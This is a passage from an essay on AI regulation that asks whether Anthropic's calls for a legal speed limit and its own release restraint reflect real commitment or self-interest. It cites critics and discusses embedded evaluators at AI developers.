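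The criticism came from both left and right. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. After Amodei published a second essay in November, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. None of this settles whether competition makes companies less careful. Executives can be right that they need a rule even if they benefit from it. In some race models, for example, firms need a rule to slow them down, and all of them would be better off with one.

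A company that calls for a common rule gives up nothing until the rule exists. Amodei presented this as an advantage, writing that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In a newsletter about his article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objected that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

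A company's actions are stronger evidence of its commitment when they involve sacrifices that its rivals don't make. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of the speed limit that Amodei wants in law, which would restrict how fast AI can help to build its successors. Two weeks is a modest sacrifice, but it could matter when companies release competing models on the same day. Anthropic's pause in general releases should cost more, since the company loses sales for as long as the pause lasts. Amodei also says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but outsiders can't easily check what it would otherwise have earned.

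Anthropic may still have acted in its own interest, since it recruits people who care about safety and a reputation for restraint may be worth more to it than two weeks. Its restraint also doesn't prove that competition makes other companies careless, but it does make it harder to dismiss Amodei's warnings as only an attempt to slow down rivals.

Private messages can be better evidence of motive than public statements, because their writers are not trying to persuade the public. Uber's messages about a race and Boeing's notes about simulator training became public only through a lawsuit and an inquiry. Embedded evaluators could see similar messages at AI developers before anything goes wrong. Karpf doubts that these evaluators will achieve much without the government penalties that support bank supervisors. But they could at least record each time managers shorten a test, and whether anyone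 mentioned a competitor at the time.
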